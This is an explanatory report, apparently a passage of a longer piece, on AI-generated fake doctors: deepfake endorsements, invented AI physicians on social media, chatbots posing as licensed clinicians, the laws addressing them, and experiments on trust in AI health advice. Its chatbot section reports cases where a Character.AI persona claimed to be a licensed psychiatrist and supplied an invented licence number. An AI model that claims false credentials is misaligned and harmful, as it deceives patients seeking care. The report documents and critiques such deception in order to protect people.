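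It's hard to tell who made money from the deepfake videos. Wellness Nest pays people who refer customers through links, and some of the links Full Fact found seemed to contain referral codes. The company said the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, but did not say whether their links had produced any sales. Full Fact also found a blog that explained how to use deepfakes to earn money from the company, including whom to impersonate and how to avoid the platforms' detection. If people follow such advice, the company selling the capsules may not know who made the video, and viewers have little chance of finding out.

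There are fakes of many other doctors too. Full Fact lists some of the late Michael Mosley, a British television doctor, and of two Stanford professors, Michael Eisenberg and Sean Mackey. In October 2026, the Paris public hospitals warned about Facebook videos in which Renaud Piarroux, a specialist in parasites, seemed to praise a "miracle" product. *Vidéo usurpant l’image d’un professeur avec de l’IA* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the hospitals filed a legal complaint. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reports that fakes of Sanjay Gupta, CNN's medical correspondent, have deceived some of his acquaintances. The Jerusalem Post adds that even other doctors have fallen for them. Strangers are unlikely to spot the fakes by looking if some people who know Gupta can't.

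### Invented doctors

*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts, in English and Spanish, that used AI-generated content to give health advice and sell supplements, guides or books. About 84 (36.2%) published videos of AI-made characters posing as doctors. In 37 cases, the account itself claimed to belong to a doctor, often one with a white coat and a stethoscope.

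The 232 accounts had more than 81.5 million followers combined. That total includes followers of AI-made grandparents and healers, and it counts someone who follows three of the accounts three times, so the number of people who follow the fake doctors is smaller.

Maldita.es also found that all 29 of the supposed doctors who posted in Spanish had published misinformation about illnesses, including roughly 12 who had published misinformation about cancer. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" said in a video that four fruits starve cancer cells, and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". A viewer who looked closely could have spotted some of the fakes. One account was called "Dra Barbara" but had a profile picture labelled "Dr K. Smith".

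Maldita.es counted only accounts that it had identified, so its figures can't show how common fake doctors are. South Korean data come closer. The Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body, gave a member of parliament figures on the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026. The news report *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?"⋯AI 사용한 '가짜 의사' 영상 판친다* (김, 2026) gives those figures. Forty-two of the videos used AI, and 24 of those impersonated doctors or other professionals. Real experts appeared in only six.

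If the other videos contained no impostors, 30 videos had an apparent expert, and the share with a real one was:

6 / (24 + 6) = 0.20

A viewer who knew only that the speaker in one of these videos seemed to be an expert should therefore have been 20% confident that the expert was real. To become 80% confident, she would have needed another cue with a likelihood ratio of 16, enough to raise her odds from 1:4 to 4:1. This calculation weights every video equally, although some had more views than others.

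The member of parliament raised the matter with Google Korea, which then reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels. It closed ten channels and deleted 31 videos on them, added missing AI labels to 13 videos, and stopped ten videos from earning money.

The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports on an analysis of 1,198 TikTok videos by Hallam, a British digital marketing agency. Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos and in 84% of the results for "health tips". The top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views. One promoted an anti-ageing remedy called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", but Hallam could not find any other trace of the product online.

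TikTok objected that the figures came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not reflect its platform accurately. Hallam benefits from publicity, but TikTok also has a commercial interest in denying the problem. The South Korean figure of 42% is a better reason to take Hallam's 40% seriously, though it comes from a different platform and country. Neither percentage is the share of videos with fake doctors, since a video can use AI in many other ways.

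Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* shows how easy it is to find accounts with AI-made doctors on TikTok. In early 2026, Science Feedback's fact-checkers searched for "doctor advice", followed the platform's suggestions for similar accounts, and found 18 within a few hours. Some of the doctors were copies of real surgeons. Most of the accounts had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had more than 14 million views.

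Most of these accounts weren't openly selling anything. Science Feedback suspects that their owners wanted to build a large audience and profit from it later. TikTok pays for videos longer than a minute from some creators who have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Popular accounts can also be sold. Goldman's advice to look for a speaker's interests doesn't help much here, because viewers won't find a shop on most of them.

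TikTok removed the accounts that had broken its impersonation rule. It also said that it had found 99.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed in one quarter before anyone reported it. That figure excludes rule-breaking content that TikTok failed to remove. If it deleted 1,000 videos, 993 of them before any report, and missed another 4,000, it could still report 99.3% after removing only a fifth of the rule-breaking videos.

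### Views, followers and belief

None of these audits shows how many people believed a fake doctor or acted on the advice. A platform may count a view when someone scrolls past after a few seconds, and some followers may be automated accounts. Comments are a little more informative. Someone thanked "Dr Alejandro Gómez" for his advice, and a viewer of the Taylor-Robinson video wrote that the products sounded worth trying "but expensive". But that video had only 459 comments, about one for every 800 views, and people who agree with a video may be more likely to comment than people who dismiss it.

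Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, said in Hallam's research, as reported by The Next Web, that many clinicians are seeing more patients who feel worried and confused because of false advice. This doesn't show how many of those patients got the advice from an AI-made doctor. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, thinks deception is underreported because victims are embarrassed. He may be right, but their embarrassment also makes his claim difficult to test.

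### Chatbots that claim a licence

A chatbot can make up new credentials when a user asks for them, whereas a video repeats the same script to everyone. The best-documented case involves Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. A Pennsylvania state investigator opened a free account and talked to "Emilie", a chatbot whose profile described it as a doctor.

Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* summarises the lawsuit that followed in May 2026. According to the state, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist who had trained at Imperial College London and could practise in Pennsylvania and the UK. It gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number and said it could assess whether medication might help a depressed patient.

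Other reports suggest that this was not an isolated case. The psychiatrist John Torous, quoted by IBTimes UK, said there was direct evidence that some chatbots will produce a fake medical licence number. The same article mentions a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. These cases show that chatbots can make such claims, but not how often. Character.AI had more than 18 million chatbots in mid-2026, and an investigator looking for a fake psychiatrist will choose the ones with medical titles, which are not a representative sample.

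Companies can also imply a qualification without inventing a licence. Doctronic, a service that renews prescriptions, markets itself as an AI doctor, but according to its terms it is unlicensed, does not practise medicine and does not give medical advice. Utah partnered with the company in January 2026 to let residents get routine refills automatically. The state's medical licensing board objected that even a refill requires clinical judgment, for example about side effects, and recommended suspending the programme pending a review.

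Nobody disputes that Doctronic is software, and patients might benefit from quicker refills. But the word "doctor" may lead them to expect training and legal responsibility that the disclaimers deny. "Emilie" raises a different problem because it claimed a licence that did not exist.

### The cues they copy

The three forms copy most of the cues that people mention in interviews and respond to in experiments, but they take these cues from different sources.

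| Cue | Deepfake of a real doctor | Invented doctor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The doctor's own | "Dr" or "Dra" in the account name | A profile or reply that claims a profession |
| Clothing and setting | Real footage, such as a conference talk | White coat, stethoscope, consulting room | At most a picture |
| Calm delivery | An imitation of the doctor's voice | A steady synthetic voice | Fluent text |
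| Years of practice | The doctor's real career | Scenes staged as if treating patients | Invented training |
| Warmth | "Women I work with", in the fake professor's script | Phrases such as "you're not alone" | Personal, emotional replies |
| Followers | Views that the fake attracts | Sometimes hundreds of thousands | Not a feature of these cases |

A cue becomes less informative as it gets easier to copy. In the earlier example, a white coat made a viewer 80% confident that a speaker was reliable. If software puts white coats on 80% of unreliable speakers, the same share as among reliable ones, the viewer's confidence falls back to 50%. The coat then no longer helps viewers recognise reliable doctors, even though those doctors haven't changed.

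Real videos suggest that coats are already close to this point. In *Pseudo-authority and Health (Mis)information on TikTok*, Pelizzari counted cues in 120 health videos from September 2024 to August 2025. Forty were openly AI-made, another 40 were probably AI-made in Pelizzari's judgment, and humans made the other 40. Combining the two AI groups gives a likelihood ratio for each cue.

| Cue | AI or probably AI | Human | Likelihood ratio for a human-made video |
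|---|---|---|---|
| Medical clothing or props | 49% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Claim to be a medical professional | 39% | 73% | 1.9 |
| Platform badge | 4% | 28% | 7.3 |
| Visual hints of authority, such as a clinical setting | 83% | 53% | 0.6 |
| Pictures of organs or other anatomy | 66% | 35% | 0.5 |

If a viewer starts out thinking a video is equally likely to be made by a human or by AI, noticing medical clothing should raise her confidence that a human made it to only 55%. Pictures of organs should make her suspect AI. A badge seems much more useful and would raise her confidence to 88%, but only 14 of the 120 videos had one. Most human-made videos had no badge, so she can't infer much from a missing one.

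Human speakers also used more cautious expressions such as "may" and "depends", at 85 per 10,000 words compared with 63 and 55 in the two AI groups. The AI videos contained about twice as many expressions of sympathy. They also tended to cite unnamed studies or doctors, state a result as certain and tell viewers what to do. Human speakers more often referred to guidelines or their own practice. These differences would be easy to change, since a scriptwriter can ask the software to be more cautious and mention a few patients.

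Pelizzari did not check whether the advice was correct, so these ratios can't show which videos to believe. A human can give bad advice, and a clinic could use an AI avatar to explain a sound guideline. Nobody else checked which videos belonged in the "probably AI" group. First aid was also a much more common topic in the human videos, which may explain some of the differences in style.

### What is still hard to fake

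Some of Goldman's five sources of evidence are easier to forge than others. Arguments are easy to forge because software can write a plausible explanation for almost any claim. Agreement on a single platform is nearly as easy, because one person can run many accounts and people who make fake doctors copy one another's scripts. Ten apparent doctors who recommend turmeric may therefore all be using the same script. Agreement recorded in surveys of doctors or official guidelines is much harder to fake, provided that the viewer finds these sources herself instead of following the speaker's link.

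Claiming a credential is easy, but getting onto a medical register still takes years of study. Checking the register is most useful for exposing invented doctors. "Emilie", for example, supplied a licence number that a user could have looked up. The check works badly for deepfakes of real doctors, because those doctors are on the register. An invented doctor with a common name might also pass, since there are presumably several real doctors called K. Smith.

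Suppose that of 100 apparent doctors, 20 are real, 50 are inventions with no entry in the register and 30 are deepfakes of registered doctors. If a viewer accepts everyone she finds in the register, she will reject the 50 inventions but keep all the deepfakes:

20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40

Her confidence doubles from 20% to 40%, but she is still more likely to be wrong than right. To do better, she has to find out whether the registered doctor really made the video. She could look for it on the doctor's own website or ask the hospital where he works, using contact details that didn't come from the video. In the Taylor-Robinson case, that would have quickly answered the question.

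People can easily hide their interests behind an affiliate link or an account that hasn't started selling yet. Track records are harder to fake if the patient has observed them herself. If a doctor has treated her for ten years, no one can copy that record with a new video, although a fake of that same doctor could exploit it. Public track records are less secure, since the fake patient reviews that Thompson describes show that people can manufacture praise even for real doctors.

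### The cost to genuine doctors

A deepfake can harm the doctor whose face it uses as well as the patients who believe it. According to Axios, patients could sue a doctor after taking a counterfeit product or following advice the doctor never gave. The American Medical Association wants guidance on how doctors should respond and whether their malpractice and cyber insurance can help. Even a doctor who proves that a video was fake might lose time, money and patients.

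Doctors who teach in public also give forgers more material. EMARKETER cites a *New York Times* interview with Gardner, who makes educational videos about nutrition and now wonders whether they merely help scammers impersonate him. Podcast guests are also easy targets because they provide an hour of clear speech and a good view of their face.

If real doctors stop posting, viewers will have even less reason to trust the ones who remain. In the South Korean sample, six of the 30 apparent experts were real. If half of those six gave up and the fakes stayed, the share would fall from 20% to 11%:

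3 / (24 + 3) = 0.11

Removing half of the fakes instead would raise it to 33%:

6 / (12 + 6) = 0.33

Viewers could protect themselves by ignoring all 30. If the real experts gave only good advice and the fakes only bad advice, this would cut over-reliance to zero but raise under-reliance to 100%. Real doctors would lose their audience because other people had copied them, and patients would miss what those doctors could have taught them.

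### Lawsuits and laws

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, under the state's existing Medical Practice Act. The act forbids people to present themselves falsely as licensed doctors and lets the state seek a court order even if no patient has been harmed. A user created the character "Emilie", but the state sued only the company, so a court has to consider whether a company can break medical licensing law through a character that one of its customers designed.

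Several US states have passed laws aimed more directly at AI. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN after a name. It also forbids interfaces that falsely imply the user is dealing with a licensed clinician, even if they never explicitly claim a licence. Athni describes narrower measures in other states. Oregon prohibits AI systems from using nursing titles, and Tennessee bars them from posing as licensed mental health professionals. Texas requires disclosure when providers use AI in diagnosis or treatment.

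*NY Bill Would Ban AI Chatbots From Impersonating Providers* reports that New York Senate Bill S7263 passed a committee unanimously in spring 2026. The bill would require companies to tell users when they are talking to AI, and would bar chatbots from giving substantive medical or legal answers while posing as licensed professionals. An opinion piece in City & State New York (2026) argues that users should be able to claim damages for bad advice from such a chatbot. It stresses that chatbots could still give general health information under the bill, and cites a television station's test of Character.AI as evidence that disclaimers aren't enough.

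A federal bill called the CHATBOT Act would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals. The White House, however, has told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too obstructive. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants Congress to ban companies from portraying chatbots as licensed clinicians, and wants the Food and Drug Administration to review chatbots whose answers amount to clinical care.

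Rules about chatbots don't stop people from making deepfakes of real doctors. *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* (Narang, 2026) covers the AMA's separate proposals on these deepfakes. In the framework itself, the AMA calls for a ban on using a doctor's identity without consent in AI content that falsely conveys the doctor's endorsement and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient. In *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem*, the AMA also proposes plain labels, digital watermarks and a fast way to get fakes removed. The AMA is a professional body, so platforms don't have to follow these proposals unless lawmakers adopt them.

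The European Union has taken a broader approach with its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which set August 2026 as the starting date for several labelling duties. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and providers of AI generators must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers until February 2027 to add these marks for generators already on the market.

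The duty to disclose seems easy to evade. TikTok already requires creators to label realistic AI content, but Science Feedback found that the accounts with fake doctors generally didn't. Someone who steals a professor's face to sell probiotics is unlikely to label the video as AI-generated. Marks that the software adds automatically don't depend on the creator's honesty. Maldita.es used one to show that Google's tools had generated the video of "Dr Alejandro Gómez", but it had to run the video through Google's Gemini to find the mark. Most viewers won't do that, so the platform would have to check for them.

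## Experiments on trust in health advice from AI

Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves are based on the idea that people will treat advice differently once they know it comes from AI. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same advice and changing only the stated author. Other experiments compare AI's answers with doctors' without saying who wrote them. Both kinds of experiment seem to test whether people trust AI, but they tend to give opposite results. People usually rate advice lower when it is labeled as AI's, but they often rate AI's answers at least as highly as doctors' when they don't know who wrote them.

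### What an AI label does

In July 2025, Landrum and colleagues had 1,502 US adults read three conversations in which fictional people asked for health advice. The adviser was "Nurse Dobson" (a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal), an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One person asked about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, one had chest discomfort and was considering going to the emergency room, and one was thinking about freezing her eggs.

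In the conversations about cholesterol and chest discomfort, about half the participants read intuitive advice, such as cutting down on saturated fat or getting emergency care. The rest read accurate but surprising advice, which endorsed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates, or suggested managing acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The table shows how much each difference changed the average ratings.

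| Comparison | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether to follow it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse or AI nurse | 0.40 higher for the human | 0.16 higher for the human |
| Human nurse or ChatGPT | 0.32 higher for the human | 0.14 higher for the human |
| Intuitive or surprising advice | 0.34 higher if intuitive | 0.28 higher if intuitive |
| The same, for cholesterol only | 0.20 higher if intuitive | 0.16 higher if intuitive |
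| The same, for chest discomfort only | 0.48 higher if intuitive | 0.41 higher if intuitive |

The nurse's lead in credibility was a Cohen's d of about a third. Intuitiveness affected credibility about as much as the source did. It had a larger effect on judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice, explaining 5% of the variation, compared with 1% for the source. The AI nurse did no better than ChatGPT on average, so giving the software a medical job title did not help.

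Participants were most reluctant to accept surprising advice about chest discomfort. Some of that caution is sensible. It is reasonable to want stronger evidence for advice to stay home than for advice to go to the emergency room, because someone who stays home with a heart attack may die, while someone who goes in with heartburn wastes an evening and perhaps a lot of money.

The AI label lowered trust, but competence ratings stayed above the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated the nurse's competence at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for the AI nurse and 4.88 for ChatGPT.

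Participants' ratings of the nurses varied with their medical scepticism, which Landrum and colleagues measured with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). They also tended to rate the human nurse as slightly less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) could be due to chance.

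This reversal is easy to exaggerate. A rough estimate from the published figures is that each standard deviation of extra scepticism raised the AI nurse's competence rating by 0.25 points and lowered the human nurse's by 0.10. Together these changes close 0.35 points of a 0.78-point gap:

0.78 / 0.35 = 2.2

Only participants more than 2.2 standard deviations more sceptical than average would prefer the AI nurse, which is one or two people in a hundred if scepticism follows a bell curve. Most sceptics probably still considered the human nurse more competent, but by a smaller margin than less sceptical participants did. Their scepticism did not benefit ChatGPT, perhaps because it is not a medical specialist. The AI nurse, however, seemed to have medical knowledge without belonging to the profession they distrusted.

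In two experiments reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI (d of 0.2 to 0.3), but equally easy to understand. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow the advice when it was labelled as involving AI (d of at least 0.31).

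Crediting a doctor alongside AI did not increase trust in the answers, although this was the only accurate label of the three, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that people also judge doctors more harshly for using AI. The 1,276 adults in the study rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if they read that the doctor used AI, even if only for administration.

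Some researchers expected an AI label to increase trust, because people might consider machines more objective than humans. A German team tested this with 1,059 people who read about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot or from a scientist. Participants considered the scientist more objective, and rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. Landrum and colleagues likewise found that AI advice about egg freezing did not seem less politically biased than a nurse's.

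All these effects depend on people noticing the label. Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who could not name the source, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment. Real users may pay less attention. In another experiment by the German team, a warning that a chatbot's data sources were unknown barely changed ratings, and 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had been told about those sources.

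### How people rate AI answers without a label

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap. They had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors graded its answers, and 56% counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

The team then ran three experiments with 100 people each. In one, participants had to say whether a doctor or AI had written an answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right. In another, participants rated answers without being told the source.

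| Average judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, since none of the differences between those two columns is significant. They were also poor at telling good AI answers from bad ones. The likelihood ratio of a participant's calling an AI answer valid was:

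0.95 / 0.87 = 1.09

The AI's answers were accurate 56% of the time, and learning that a participant considered one valid should have raised someone's confidence in it only to 58%.

The result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four doctors marked it "maybe" or worse, so many of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong. The four doctors also knew that AI had written the answers. When other doctors graded the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and those of the HealthTap doctors. Experts, too, seem to have rated answers lower when they knew AI had written them.

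The HealthTap doctors might have done better with more time or an editor. They were typing short replies on a website, and one misspelled both "if" and "circulation" while explaining how to tape a finger. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, rating them 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for the AI's.

GPT-3 is also long out of date. Current models presumably make fewer mistakes, but readers might find those that remain at least as hard to spot because the writing has improved too.

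### Both effects in one experiment

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, GPT-4, and tested the effect of an answer's text separately from the effect of its label. Each of their 142 participants read six answers to health questions. One group read only answers by human professionals, and the other read only answers by GPT-4. The researchers had matched the GPT-4 answers for length and checked them against the professionals' versions. Every participant saw three answers labelled as human and three labelled as AI, regardless of who had written them. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

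| Real author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |

Participants trusted text more when it was labelled as human, whoever had written it, and trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than human text under either label. The label made a difference of 0.22 points and the text itself 0.08, so correctly labelled AI answers scored lower than correctly labelled human ones. AI text labelled as human scored highest, and videos with an invented doctor present AI text in the same way.

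The evidence for the label's effect is much stronger than the evidence for the text's effect, because every participant saw both labels, while the texts were compared between two groups of about 71 people. Among answers labelled as human, scores for GPT-4's answers and the professionals' answers did not differ significantly. It is safer to conclude that participants trusted GPT-4's writing at least as much as the professionals' than that they trusted it more. About nine in ten participants were aged 18 to 34, so older patients might respond differently.

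### Why people mark down the label and like the prose

These results are compatible if trust in AI depends on whether readers know that AI wrote the text. A reader who doesn't know the author can judge only the text, and AI writes clear, orderly text that looks complete. When a label identifies the author, she also considers what she believes about doctors and machines. One of Sun's participants trusted professionals more because they had learned facts at school, while AI had learned from sources that weren't all factual. Others trusted AI because it drew on more research than one person could read.

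The experiments also exclude some reasons people might trust AI or doctors. When researchers put two labels on identical text, AI can't gain trust by writing better, and when they remove the labels, doctors get no credit for their training and licence. At home, people may compare a chatbot with someone other than a doctor. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, considers its advice "better than what you would get from your second cousin". In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, participants rated advice lower when an AI chatbot had supposedly written it, but they were about equally interested in trying the service. Given the option to save a link to it, 18.5% did so when it was a chatbot and 19.3% when it was a doctor.

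Marking down an AI label can be reasonable even if AI is as accurate as doctors. Suppose that doctors and a chatbot both answer 80% of questions correctly, which is odds of 4 to 1. Doctors write clearly in 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones, because confusion about the medicine tends to show in the writing. The chatbot writes clearly 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The odds that a clear answer is right are then:

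- From a doctor: 4 × 0.60/0.30 = 8 to 1, or 89%
- From the chatbot: 4 × 0.95/0.95 = 4 to 1, or 80%

A reader who doesn't know who wrote the answers may trust both as much as a doctor's clear answer deserves, which is too much for the chatbot's. An AI label lets her ignore how clear the chatbot's answer is. These percentages are invented, but the example shows how someone could reasonably like a text and then trust it less on learning where it came from.

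The label experiments can't show whether people who trust AI less do so by the right amount, because that depends on how accurate the AI is, and the advice in these experiments was sound. In Shekar's third experiment, a "Doctor" label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones. Labels might matter more when the answers are accurate, but with only 100 people and three labels, the difference might also be due to chance.

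Readers can also base their beliefs about who wrote advice on the text itself. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI's psychological advice from an expert's, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. The belief may have raised their ratings, but they may also have liked an answer and concluded that an expert must have written it.

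The amount of information in AI's answers may be another persuasive cue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and champion debaters try to change people's minds about British policies. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and the AI 294. After coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 percentage points. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and typing speed, its advantage disappeared. Because they changed both together, it is hard to know which mattered more. People also hold different kinds of beliefs about policies than about a rash. But if patients respond similarly, they may take a long, fast answer as a sign of expertise, though Goldman considered quick replies a weak sign of it even in people.

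### Faces, voices and willingness to act

An AI adviser can also have a face. Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message that recommended either a mammogram or psychotherapy. It came from a human professional or from a lifelike avatar of the same person, which the researchers openly identified as AI. The avatar seemed less trustworthy (5.08 compared with 5.73 out of 7) and slightly less accurate. Yet the women who saw it were just as willing to act on the message, at 4.82 compared with 4.72. (The paper also reports that the avatar seemed eerier, but the averages in its table show the reverse.)

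Lower trust therefore need not mean lower willingness to comply. Sartore and Signori suggest that when a message concerns a woman's own health, she pays more attention to what it recommends than to who delivers it. Alternatively, many of the women may have decided about mammograms years ago, in which case neither messenger would have changed much. The experiment can't rule this out because every group saw a message. The effect of the source also differed between mammograms and psychotherapy, so an average effect near zero could hide effects in opposite directions.

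*AI Can Correct but Not Convince* reports an experiment in which 996 participants watched a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation. Most then watched a second video correcting it, while a comparison group saw no correction. The speaker in the correction was a scientist or an influencer, appeared human or AI-made, and spoke neutrally or emotionally. The corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25% compared with no correction, and AI speakers were as effective as human ones. But participants rated the human speakers as more trustworthy and were more willing to share their videos. People who tended to defer to AI showed no such preference.

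This is stronger evidence that a speaker can change minds without earning as much trust, at least when participants may have picked up the belief only a minute earlier. Whether the speaker was a scientist or an influencer made no difference either. The lower willingness to share still matters, because a correction must reach people before it can persuade them.

A human-sounding voice seems to matter even less. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a German experiment in which 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI recommendation. One voice had humanlike breaths and hesitations, and the other was flat and mechanical. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions. When the recommendation contradicted their choice, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time.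 When it agreed, they almost never changed it and became more confident.

The researchers describe this as confirmation bias, although someone with good reason to trust the program would behave in much the same way. There was no such reason here, because the recommendations came from a script that agreed with half of each participant's choices and was no more likely to agree when the participant was right. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Participants who gained confidence from its agreement had learned nothing about the patient, but they had no way of knowing that. The sample was small and came mostly from the researchers' own networks, so the 45.7% may not hold for the public.

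### What happens when people use a chatbot

In most of these experiments, participants judged advice that someone else had requested. A 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, notes that the experiments it found on symptom advice mainly measured what people intended to do. Andrew Bean of Oxford University and his colleagues came closer to real use by giving people medical scenarios and having them question a chatbot themselves. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, and that 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room.

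*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI identified the condition in 94.5% of cases when researchers gave it the scenarios directly, but in only 34.5% when laypeople talked to it. The paper attributes the gap mainly to incomplete or misleading information from users.

Bean gives the example of two users with the same scenario, in which the condition was life-threatening. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that user to the emergency room. The other described the pain less dramatically, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying at home.

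Judging the source correctly would not have helped the second user, because the same chatbot gave the first user good advice. Lange's advice to hold back when the system has missed something relevant would not have helped much either. Doctors learn to ask how severe a headache is, but a user who doesn't know that severity matters can't know that the chatbot has missed it.

These chatbots date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI notes that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and argues that it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models may well do better, but greater medical knowledge alone can't help much. A model that identified every condition from a full description would gain only 5.5 percentage points on the 94.5%, while 60 points were lost when users talked to the chatbots. To recover those 60 points, a chatbot has to get the right facts from users and explain its answer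 so that they act on it.

More recent models can also misjudge urgency when no layperson is involved. Riddle describes a study by Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai and his colleagues in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. Nadkarni said that ChatGPT handled textbook emergencies correctly but did poorly at judging how long a patient could wait. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people really use ChatGPT.

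A much larger study than Bean's suggests that chatbots can get some of the missing information by asking for it. From June 2025 to April 2026, Breda and colleagues, then at Google, let 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions and were, on average, about 28% more accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used a doctor's standard questions and those that chose their own.

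The agent also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors could not ask their own questions. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first five suggestions, so even a correct answer could include up to four wrong diagnoses. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers could not check those diagnoses independently. The accuracy figures measure the agent's suggestions, not the users' decisions, so they can't show whether anyone with a dangerous headache went to hospital sooner.

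## Tests of AI adviser designs and what they imply

A chatbot that asks follow-up questions gets more diagnoses right, but correct diagnoses help only the users who accept them. A good design also leads users to reject wrong diagnoses. One way to compare designs is to count the correct diagnoses users accept plus the wrong ones they reject.

Suppose three chatbots give the same 100 answers to yes-or-no health questions, 80 right and 20 wrong. Design A sounds sure of everything. Design B puts the same stern warning on every answer. Design C expresses doubt only about the kinds of questions it answers unreliably. The acceptance rates in the table are invented.

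| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no warning | 95% (76) | 90% (18) | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| B: blanket warning | 70% (56) | 65% (13) | 56 + 7 = 63 |
| C: doubt where it is unreliable | 90% (72) | 30% (6) | 72 + 14 = 86 |

Lower trust alone is not an improvement. B's users trust their chatbot less than A's users do, and they make 15 fewer good decisions because the warning keeps them from following 20 right answers and only five wrong ones.

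Counting good decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, although taking a wrong dose can do more harm than ignoring a right one. If following wrong advice is w times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the total harm is:

- Design A: 18w + 4
- Design B: 13w + 24
- Design C: 6w + 8

The blanket warning (B) does less harm than no warning (A) only if following bad advice is more than four times as harmful as missing good advice (w > 4). C does less harm than B whatever w is, and less harm than A unless missing good advice is more than three times as harmful as following bad advice.

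Researchers can't distinguish B from C by measuring only trust, because both could lower it, so they also have to include some wrong advice.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, did this with 404 people in the US. They asked eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer and that search engines don't answer directly. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these groups, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In the other two, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Everyone could search the internet.

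| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct out of 100 if the AI were right on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 77 |
| "I'm not sure" on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% | 82 |
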